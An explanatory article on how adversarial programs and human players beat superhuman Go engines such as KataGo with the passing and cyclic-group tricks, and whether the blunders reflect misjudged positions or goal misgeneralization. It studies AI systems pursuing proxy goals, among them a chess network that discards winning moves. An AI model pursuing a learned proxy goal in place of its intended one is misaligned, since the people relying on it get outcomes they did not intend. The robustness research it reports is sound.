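# Cyclic-group blunders in superhuman Go engines: misjudged positions or wrong goals?

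## What does a reader need to know about Go and KataGo?

Go is a board game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free and open-source program, plays better than any human, but it has a weakness that a strong amateur can learn to exploit. The amateur leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and it usually loses the game as a result. Other top Go programs make the same mistake. Two different faults could cause it, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of Go and a rough idea of how the program chooses its moves.

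### Groups, liberties and eyes

Stones stay where the players put them unless the opponent captures them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. (Players also use the word loosely for stones that they could connect whenever they liked.) An empty point next to a group is a liberty. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a pair side by side has six. Each enemy stone placed next to a group takes away one liberty, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

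An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent can fill a one-point eye only as the last step of a capture, when the group has no other liberties, because a stone played there earlier would have no liberties of its own. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning it cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does, even if its stones stay on the board until the end of the game. A group is unsettled if its fate depends on who moves next. Whether a group is alive, dead or unsettled is called its status.

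Many fights come down to a capturing race, in which two groups without two eyes try to fill each other's liberties first. Suppose a black group has four liberties and the white group next to it has three, with no eyes and no liberties in common. White moves first and loses anyway:

| Move | Black group's liberties | White group's liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 |
| White fills one | 3 | 3 |
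| Black fills one | 3 | 2 |
| White fills one | 2 | 2 |
| Black fills one | 2 | 1 |
| White fills one | 1 | 1 |
| Black captures | 1 | 0 |

So if it is Black's turn at four against three, Black can play one move elsewhere and still win the race. At three against three, the same move loses the group. A player who counts four when there are three may lose the group by playing a move that would have been sensible if the count were right. To a spectator, it will look as if the player didn't care about the group.

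A cyclic group is a large group that forms a ring around other stones. In the games discussed here, the stones inside the ring belong to the opponent, who also has stones outside it. The rules treat a ring like any other group. Its liberties are the empty points next to it, inside and outside, each counted once, and to survive it must have two eyes or win a capturing race.

Small closed loops are ordinary and different from cyclic groups. Eight stones around one empty point in the open board form an eye and its walls, which helps the group live. The space inside a cyclic group is not an eye as long as the enemy stones there are alive, and the ring may be only a long, thin wall with enemy stones on both sides.

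### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's creator is the programmer David Wu. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, set out the original design. The program first turns the position into 18 board-sized sheets of zeros and ones, plus ten numbers for the rules in force and similar matters. Most of the sheets hold what one would expect, such as the stones of each side and the last five moves. But some hold facts about the position that the program works out from the rules before the network does anything:

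- Three sheets mark the stones that have exactly one, two or three liberties. A group with four or more gets no mark, so the network has to judge larger counts for itself.
- Four sheets deal with ladders. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker puts the fleeing stones in atari again and again until they run out of room. The sheets mark stones that a ladder can capture, now or in the two previous turns, and moves that would catch the opponent in one.
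- Two sheets mark areas that are safe even if their owner never answers another move there.

Leela Zero, an older open-source program that follows DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero almost exactly, gets none of this help. Its input consists of each side's stones over the last eight positions and the side to move. Its network had to learn from scratch whatever it computes about liberties, which matters for explaining why engines blunder with cyclic groups.

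From there the sheets go through a deep neural network. Each layer produces a new stack of board-shaped sheets, called channels, filled with numbers called activations. The largest network in Wu's main training run had 20 blocks of layers with 256 channels each. Nearly all the layers after the first compute each point's new value from the three-by-three patch around it, so information about a distant stone travels one point per layer. A few blocks also take the average and the maximum of some channels over the whole board and feed the results back to every point. This lets global facts, such as who is ahead, reach every point quickly, but an average doesn't record where on the board anything was.

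The network's outputs are its heads. The policy head assigns a probability to each possible move. The value head estimates the chance of winning, and the ownership head predicts, point by point, who will own the board at the end of the game. Training adjusts all of them together to reduce a single error measure, whose main terms are

$$L = 1.5\,E_{\text{result}} + E_{\text{policy}} + 1.5\,E_{\text{owner}} + \dots$$

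Each $E$ is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, so it grows as that probability shrinks. For $E_{\text{result}}$, the right answer is the actual result of the game, so the value head learns to predict who won. For $E_{\text{policy}}$, many moves are partly right, each counting roughly in proportion to the effort the search spent on it, so the policy head learns to predict which moves a search would favor. For $E_{\text{owner}}$, the right answer is the final owner of a point, and the error is an average over the whole board, so ownership errors weigh about as much as errors about the result. The omitted terms are for the final score and the opponent's reply, plus a penalty on large weights.

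Wu added the ownership target because a win or loss alone gives the network too little information to learn from efficiently. If KataGo loses a game by misjudging one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, whereas the ownership error is concentrated in that corner. In two-day test runs, training without the ownership and score targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The ownership head is also useful here because it gives an observer a forecast of each group's fate. If it assigns the points under a ring to KataGo with near certainty, the network is predicting that the ring will survive.

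KataGo doesn't simply play the policy head's favourite. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before choosing a move is its number of visits. At every branch the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + 1.1\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the mean evaluation of the positions searched after the move, $p$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $n$ is the number of visits it has already had, and $T$ is the total number of visits for all the moves at that branch. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has visited little. After 100 visits, a move with a probability of 50% and 49 visits gets a bonus of 0.11, the same as a move with a probability of 1% and no visits. The search therefore does eventually try moves that the policy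 head rates poorly, but it is slow to do so, and the evaluations it averages come from the same network. It can correct a mistake by the network only by reading ahead to positions that the network evaluates correctly.

KataGo trains on games it plays against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Wu's main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games. On a quarter of the turns, the program searched up to 1,000 positions (600 early in the run), and it kept only those turns for training. It did a quick search on the rest so that it could finish more games. Each new network learned from recent games and replaced the current one only if it won at least half of a 200-game match against it.

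None of these training targets rewards building or abandoning rings. They also don't determine how the trained network plays in positions that self-play seldom reaches.

### How strong is it in 2026?

By 2022, KataGo's policy head played at roughly the level of Europe's top hundred players without any search, and a small amount of search made KataGo stronger than any human. Training has continued since then. According to the project's training site, volunteers have contributed more than 106 million self-play games to a public run that began in November 2020. On 29 July 2026, the project published its first official release that supports transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In a transformer, every point of the board can exchange information with every other point within one layer. The developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all their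 predecessors, and in late August the project began switching self-play to them. The highest-rated network on the site is now a transformer. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they are a good guide to progress among those networks but a poor guide to how much stronger KataGo is than human players.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*). Amateurs had already beaten KataGo with the ring trick, so PC Gamer's description of Shin as the first human to defeat it, in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, needs qualifying. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully called him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official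 game, though with a two-stone handicap.

The handicap is large at this level. Black puts two stones on the board before White's first move, and White gets half a point of compensation for moving second, compared with about 7.5 in an even game. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5 points and his estimated chance of winning at 99%. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours plus overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop computing during Shin's turns.

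In *go lives* (2026), Lantz asked the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the result. Morse was astonished by the margin of the last game. FineArt, another top program, wins about nine in ten casual games against professionals at the same handicap. But he noted that KataGo seemed to be playing without the handicap mode that makes it more aggressive when it starts from behind. Three games under these conditions suggest that the best human is closer to KataGo than most people had assumed, but not that the two are equal. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, takes for granted that humans can no longer compete with top engines on even terms.

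Morse was firm that the ring trick played no part in Shin's wins, but two of his other remarks are relevant to it. He thought Shin had out-read KataGo, meaning that Shin was better at working out sequences of moves, and that the engine's real advantage was in judging who stands better in a given position. If he is right, much of KataGo's strength depends on the network's evaluations, and a blind spot there would seriously weaken its play. He also pointed out that KataGo uses its estimate of the score when it picks moves, so it will prefer a win by several points to a win by half a point. KataGo therefore pursues something besides winning, but that preference can hardly explain the ring blunders, because losing a huge group means losing points as well as the game.

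The best player alive plays KataGo only when given a head start. Yet when KataGo plays without search, it loses over 99% of its games against programs trained to exploit it, a figure that *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites from the original research. Does KataGo lose the ring of stones because it misreads the position while still playing to win, or because its training left it with some aim other than winning?

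## How does the attack work, and how did people copy it?

People learned the ring trick from a computer program. In 2022 a group of researchers, several of them at FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, set out to find weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the finished work, and calls KataGo the victim and the second program the adversary. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and KataGo could respond with any legal move.

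### Training a program to beat one opponent

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary played only against KataGo, whose network stayed frozen in each game, so KataGo couldn't learn from its losses. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker is assumed to be able to see what the victim's network outputs for any position, but not its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access.

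The adversary used that access in its tree search. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searcher would, which makes sense in self-play but not against a different program. So on KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary sampled moves from KataGo's own policy head. On its own turns, it chose moves by nearly the same rule as KataGo's search. It was therefore searching for moves that work against KataGo in particular. A move that any club player would punish can score well if KataGo's policy head rarely proposes the punishment.

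Sampling from the policy head models KataGo well when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. A more accurate variant ran a full KataGo search at every position where KataGo was to move. This multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers used it only in some tests.

The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels for the strongest KataGo network it faced. It started from random weights, and a random player loses to KataGo every time. It could still learn from those losses because it was trained on the same extra targets as KataGo, including ownership. The researchers also started it against an easy opponent, an early KataGo checkpoint without search, and moved it on to a later checkpoint once it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs,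 once the adversary had beaten the strongest checkpoint without search, the researchers let that checkpoint search with 2 visits a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. In these last stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving up.

### The passing trick

In the first attack found this way, which did not involve rings, the adversary secured one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It then placed a few stones in KataGo's area and passed. When KataGo also passed, the game ended and KataGo lost.

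The trick depends on how computers score a finished game. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which had appeared in KataGo's training at least as often as any other rule set. Under these rules, stones are removed only if an algorithm can prove them dead even when the other side never answers another move. The adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board because they could have lived if KataGo had ignored them. An empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody, so those few stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

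Wang and colleagues examined 250 games of this k, with KataGo playing without search. It passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) recounts that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit because it works only under computer scoring. Others guessed that KataGo was following human custom by passing in a game that people would call won, which would mean it was playing for something other than the official result. But the optional settings that make KataGo pass like a human were off, and the network received the rules in force as input. KataGo's forecasts also point to a misjudgment, since its value head predicted a win in games that KataGo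 was about to lose.

Training the attack took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but 15% when KataGo used just 8 visits a move. An early version of the work, Wang's *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported only this attack.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside completely safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patch barely changed KataGo's strength. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. The patch did add one weakness, because passing is the right move in certain standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. One adversary learned to steer the patched program into these standoffs,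 but it lost to the original KataGo.

### From large groups to rings

The researchers retrained the adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, and this time it learned, in stages, to exploit rings. A Go expert on the team reviewed games sampled from the whole training run and found that the early wins, mostly against weak checkpoints, followed no plan a human could recognize.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was letting KataGo build one enormous group with few liberties and leaving many single stones in atari around it. KataGo often caused the group's capture itself by filling one of its last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected. Most of these groups weren't rings, so KataGo's trouble with the liberties of large groups seems to extend beyond rings, though this version of the attack almost never beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. From around 270 million steps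 the adversary used mostly rings, and by about 500 million it was learning to induce the decisive mistake more moves before the capture, which makes the mistake harder for a search to find.

One of the weakest checkpoints resisted the large-group attack better than much stronger ones did. The expert thought it also missed the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

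The finished adversary, with 600 visits a move, got these results against the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time:

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| No search | original | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | patched | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 | original | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | original | 82% of 50 |
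| 10 million | original | 72% of 50 |

The results against the original version show that the patch didn't create the weakness. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could easily be off by a dozen percentage points in either direction, but even the low end is remarkable given that ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions, which suggests that it wasn't winning by reading further ahead.

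Few of the games were close. In the games in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* against an engine using ten million visits, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it loses badly unless it captures the ring.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as was spent on KataGo, although a checkpoint from roughly halfway through that computing was already winning 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Much of the computing went to KataGo's own searches in the later stages. The adversary needed about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

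According to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the network attacked in all these results dates from June 2022, before KataGo's training included any ring positions, and later networks are harder to beat this way.

### A player that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the study's two lead authors, beat the ring adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The researchers put the ring adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ended up at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

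This would be impossible if skill at Go were a single quantity. The usual rating system, Elo, assumes that it is. A player whose rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The adversary loses to people who have only just learned to play, even though its results against KataGo imply a superhuman rating. Its 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 rating points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would rate about 4,500 on a scale where the best human stood at 3,845, and KataGo is stronger still with 4,096 visits. The adversary would therefore rate above 5,100 and lose to the world's best player less than once in a thousand games.

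Beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers looked for this pattern, called non-transitivity, because it distinguishes an exploit from ordinary improvement. If the adversary had found a more efficient way to become good at Go, it would beat beginners too. A player that beats only KataGo must rely on something particular to KataGo.

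One flaw in the test is that the adversary's search treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped the adversary much, since the attack often fails even against other checkpoints of KataGo. To check whether any sufficiently strange play would beat KataGo, they also wrote four simple programs, which played random moves, filled in the edge, spiralled inwards or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge-filler won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo without search, but none of the four did well once KataGo was patched or had even 4 visits. The weakness is therefore specific, but an opponent could exploit a wrong goal as reliably as a wrong count of liberties.

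### What happens in a typical game

In the game that Wang and colleagues annotate in detail, a patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary plays White and opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human in its place would also be well ahead.

At move 20 White starts building the bait, a compact group in one quarter of the board that any experienced player would call dead. Elsewhere White stays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and lets Black dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the attack later, because a player so strong in an area can usually ignore a few enemy moves there safely.

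White starts using the dead stones, its bait, at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, White gradually surrounds Black's stones in the top left and leads Black to join them into a loop around the bait, with White's new stones outside. The bait is dead only if the loop lives, and it takes up the space where the loop might have made eyes.

Until White plays move 189, Black can save the ring with a straightforward move and go on to win by a huge margin. The researchers think someone who had been playing for only a few months might find that move. KataGo, as Black, plays somewhere else. In these games, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. After move 189, nothing can save the ring. The game lasts another 109 moves, but Black never comes close to making up the loss.

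The team's expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them it set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but failed to, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. Those moves could mean that KataGo had detected the danger, but most were also ordinary ways to tidy up a game with a big lead.

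### How Kellin Pelrine learned it

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, is an American player one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. He studied the adversary's games until he could play the attack himself, without a computer's help during the game. His method goes roughly as follows:

1. Set up a group in an area that the engine can surround, and let it, or tempt it to, so that its stones form a ring.
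2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine starts to defend.

While doing this he also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Four of his games show the timing:

| Opponent | Inner group or frame of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | resigned at move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | resigned at move 199 |
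| JBXKata005 | move 41 | move 133 | ring captured at move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | move 38 | move 141 | resigned at move 227 |

By move 95 of the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was the one that filled the gap in its ring. An engine can therefore form a ring by playing good local moves, without any preference for rings. The blunder comes later, when the engine fails to defend the ring. In the games against Leela Zero and against JBXKata005 with the handicap, the engine still had ways to save the ring after Pelrine had surrounded it, but used none of them.

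JBXKata005 was a customised KataGo and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 even games against it. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave it three, five and nine extra stones at the start and won each time. Shin Jin-seo received only two in his match, and a professional who received nine would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine did less well against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, winning six of nine games according to FAR AI.

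### Who can do it, and against which engines

Wang, a novice, beat the adversary, while Pelrine, a strong amateur, used its tricks to beat KataGo. Accounts of this research can give the impression that any beginner can beat KataGo. Scientific American, for example, reports in consecutive sentences that amateurs could beat the adversary and that humans could adopt its tricks to beat KataGo. FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* also refers to "human amateurs" beating these engines, which can be confusing because an amateur in Go can be anyone from a newcomer to a player of Pelrine's strength.

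Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*. The same article puts the requirement at intermediate level or above. Reports from players who tried it in late 2022 are consistent with this. One wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that KataGo had let a large group die but still won, because he hadn't kept enough of the rest of the board. A later post in the thread described a win against a KataGo bot, but the bot was limited to about 50 visits a move. Those who succeeded included a 5-kyu player, a rank well past the beginner stage but below the dan ranks.

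Other engines have the same weakness. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had noticed it well before anyone trained an adversary. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled testing Leela Zero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021. All of them misjudged rings as KataGo did. Wang and colleagues didn't know this when they trained the adversary, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce such positions on purpose, game after game.

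The researchers also ran the adversary against two of these engines without further training (zero-shot transfer). It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. An earlier ELF network with the same amount of search had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, so it is striking that a player of novice strength won at all. Wang has confirmed that these wins came from the ring attack.

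The rates are low partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, while Leela Zero and ELF kept playing different ones. The adversary had also adapted to KataGo's play during training. Humans transfer the attack to other engines more easily. Besides Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero, Wang and colleagues list successful human attacks on ELF OpenGo, on FineArt, and on Sai, another open-source engine. The hand-made liberty counts in KataGo's input can't explain the blunder in both KataGo and Leela Zero, because Leela Zero's network doesn't receive them.

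## How could one tell a misjudged position from a wrong goal?

An engine that misjudges its ring as safe could play exactly the same moves as an engine whose goal doesn't include saving the ring. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when any trained system does badly in an unfamiliar situation. They call it a capability failure if the system's skills break down there, and goal misgeneralization if its skills still work but serve the wrong aim.

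### Two kinds of failure

The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It got through the level competently but went to the wrong place, whereas dying or getting stuck on the way would have been a capability failure.

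To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two ways of explaining a sequence of actions $\tau$. One treats it as the work of an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other as the output of a device $d$ that follows a fixed rule with no aim:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, one policy walked to where the goal used to be. Its actions had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation fit much better. Another policy had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. Its figures were 72 and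 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better.

This definition is awkward for Go. KataGo plays purposefully through most of a game that it loses to the ring trick, so the agent explanation could easily fit its play better. The game would then count as goal misgeneralization even if KataGo's only fault was miscounting one group.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply that term only when the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. They provisionally define a system as capable if it would need little further tuning to do the task well, compared with training from scratch. If it lacks that ability, they call the problem a capability failure. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire.

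The record so far suggests that a little tuning would not teach KataGo to defend its rings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new ring attack that won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even though ring positions had been added to the training well over a year earlier.

The other half of the definition requires KataGo to be doing something else well while it loses. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to check this. Its agents scored badly on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal required different behavior, so the researchers also scored them on the proxy. The agents did well on it, which ruled out plain incompetence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise requires robust capability at the wrong goal. For KataGo, someone would have to identify a goal that it achieves while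 losing its cyclic group.

The distinction matters because fixing one fault can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using learned models of how the world works and of what is desirable. A better model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the model of what is desirable is biased, better planning makes the system more efficient at reaching the wrong outcomes.

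### Four explanations of the blunder

If the blunder is a misjudgment, KataGo's network evaluates a doomed ring as alive, and KataGo then chooses moves that would be sensible for a living ring. A player who counts four liberties when there are three makes a similar mistake.

**Proxy goal.** KataGo registers the danger but is playing for something else, such as points or territory. Points are the obvious suspect because KataGo's creator deliberately made the program care about them. In the version that Wu describes, the search maximises roughly

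$$u=\pm 1+0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{19}\right)$$

on a full-sized board. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $x$ is the final margin in points, and $x_0$ is the margin that the network predicts when the search begins. Finishing 19 points better than predicted adds 0.2, which is worth as much as ten percentage points of winning chance. So KataGo might accept a slightly riskier line to win by more. But the points term always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so no number of points can make up for turning a sure win into a sure loss. Leela Zero also misjudges rings, and it has no points term at all. A proxy that the network picked up in training, without anyone putting it there, is harder to rule out.

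In an **override**, part of the network detects that the ring is in danger, but some other tendency determines the move. For example, KataGo is usually far ahead in these games, so a habit of playing quiet moves when ahead might outweigh the detected danger.

The capture lies more moves ahead than the engine can search, and the network could not be expected to detect it without search. Human players have the same limitation.

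The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Estimated chance of winning | Readout of the ring's status | More search | Correcting the network's estimate of the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgment | Stays high even after the ring is beyond saving | "Alive" for a dead ring | Helps slowly, since the search relies on the same faulty evaluations | KataGo defends the ring if it still can |
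| Proxy goal | Falls when KataGo neglects the ring, but KataGo neglects it anyway | Correct | Helps little, or makes KataGo better at pursuing the proxy | Changes nothing, since the estimate was already right |
| Override | Higher after the saving move than after the move KataGo's policy head favours | Correct in at least some layers | Helps quickly, since the evaluations favour the saving move | Changes nothing, but weakening the competing tendency helps |
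| Limited search depth | High until the capture is close enough to read out | Wrong early on, correct near the capture | Cures the problem once the search reads far enough | KataGo defends the ring |

An estimate of 99% may be correct while KataGo can still save its ring and win. A better test of whether it misjudges positions is to look at its estimates once the ring is already lost, and to compare its estimate after a saving move with its estimate after a move elsewhere.

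Misjudgment and limited search depth are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart, because both predict misplaced confidence and both predict that KataGo would defend the ring if it evaluated the position correctly. Their predictions differ most when the capture is only a few moves away. If the only problem were search depth, the network alone or a modest search should get those positions right. Both problems can also occur together, since a search that stops too early relies on the network's evaluation of the position where it stopped.

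KataGo's ownership head predicts group status, but Wang and colleagues note that the program doesn't use this output when it plays, so overwriting it wouldn't change the move. An experimenter would have to alter the activations that the ownership, value and policy heads share. A reader commenting on the article by Gleave and colleagues proposed such an experiment, to find where in the network the value estimate goes wrong and which edits would correct it.

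### A chess network that drops the winning move

Researchers have found an override in another game. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which is a different program from Leela Zero. Much like KataGo, it learns from self-play and combines a policy head and a value head with tree search. They examined a 15-layer transformer, mostly without search. Erik Jenner and colleagues had already shown that this network looks ahead, in that its activations represent future moves and these representations influence the move it chooses.

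To find out which move the network would choose if it stopped partway through, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the later layers' contributions and fed the result into the policy head, a technique called the logit lens. They checked that these early answers were meaningful by playing the policies from different layers against each other. The policy read from the input alone was rated 351 Elo. The rating rose to 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, while the full network reached 2,268.

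They then examined chess puzzles with a single clearly best line of play. In many of them, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could evidently follow the idea: after the first correct move was made for it, it had to give each of its own later moves in the winning line a probability above 50%. About 46% of the winning lines ended in checkmate, and 87% involved a sacrifice, in which the player gives up material for a larger gain. In 68% of the puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move, with no check or capture.

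Several results suggest that the network had worked out the answer:

- In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head chose.
- In 63.4%, the correct move was still on top when only the last step of the last layer remained.
- The look-ahead machinery was working. One connection in the network carries information from the square where the player's second move lands back to the square where the first one lands. (The researchers call the second move the third, because they count the opponent's reply in between.) In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting it had a larger effect on the correct move than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same attention head together.
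- A probe could read that later move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. Some of the gap may reflect the puzzles themselves, since probes on untrained networks also did worse on the forgotten ones.

What pushed the correct move aside? The researchers suspected a preference for safe play. They measured it with hand-written formulas from an older version of another chess engine, Stockfish, which score such things as the safety of a king or the threats against a player. For a formula $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated

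$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s'_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s'_m$ is the position after the move. The result is the average change in $c$ that the layer's preferred moves would bring about. Early and middle layers leaned towards attack, and the late layers put more weight on safety.

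To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers steered the network's activations. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that made the network's moves reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way. At layer 13, this raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The best setting solved 519 puzzles that the network had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

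That last figure probably overstates the role of the override. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the steering made its play bolder generally, which helps on puzzles. The value head's evaluation and the late disappearance of the correct move are better evidence that the network found the move and then discarded it. The steering and look-ahead experiments also cover only one network, although forgotten puzzles occur in other Leela networks.

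Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective was the cause. Like KataGo's, this policy head learns to imitate a search, so they ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The complete engine also finds the solution with enough search, but it needs more than it would using the policy read from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

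This case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Safe play usually coincides with winning but doesn't in these puzzles, which is how a proxy goal behaves. The network also meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that it have the necessary ability. But it still solves most puzzles, including many that call for a sacrifice, so its caution is more a bias in the policy head than a goal that governs its play. Its value head also mostly gets the answer right. If KataGo's ring blunders had the same cause, its value head would rate the saving move above the alternatives, and a moderate search would usually find it.

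### Is a wrong value estimate itself a wrong goal?

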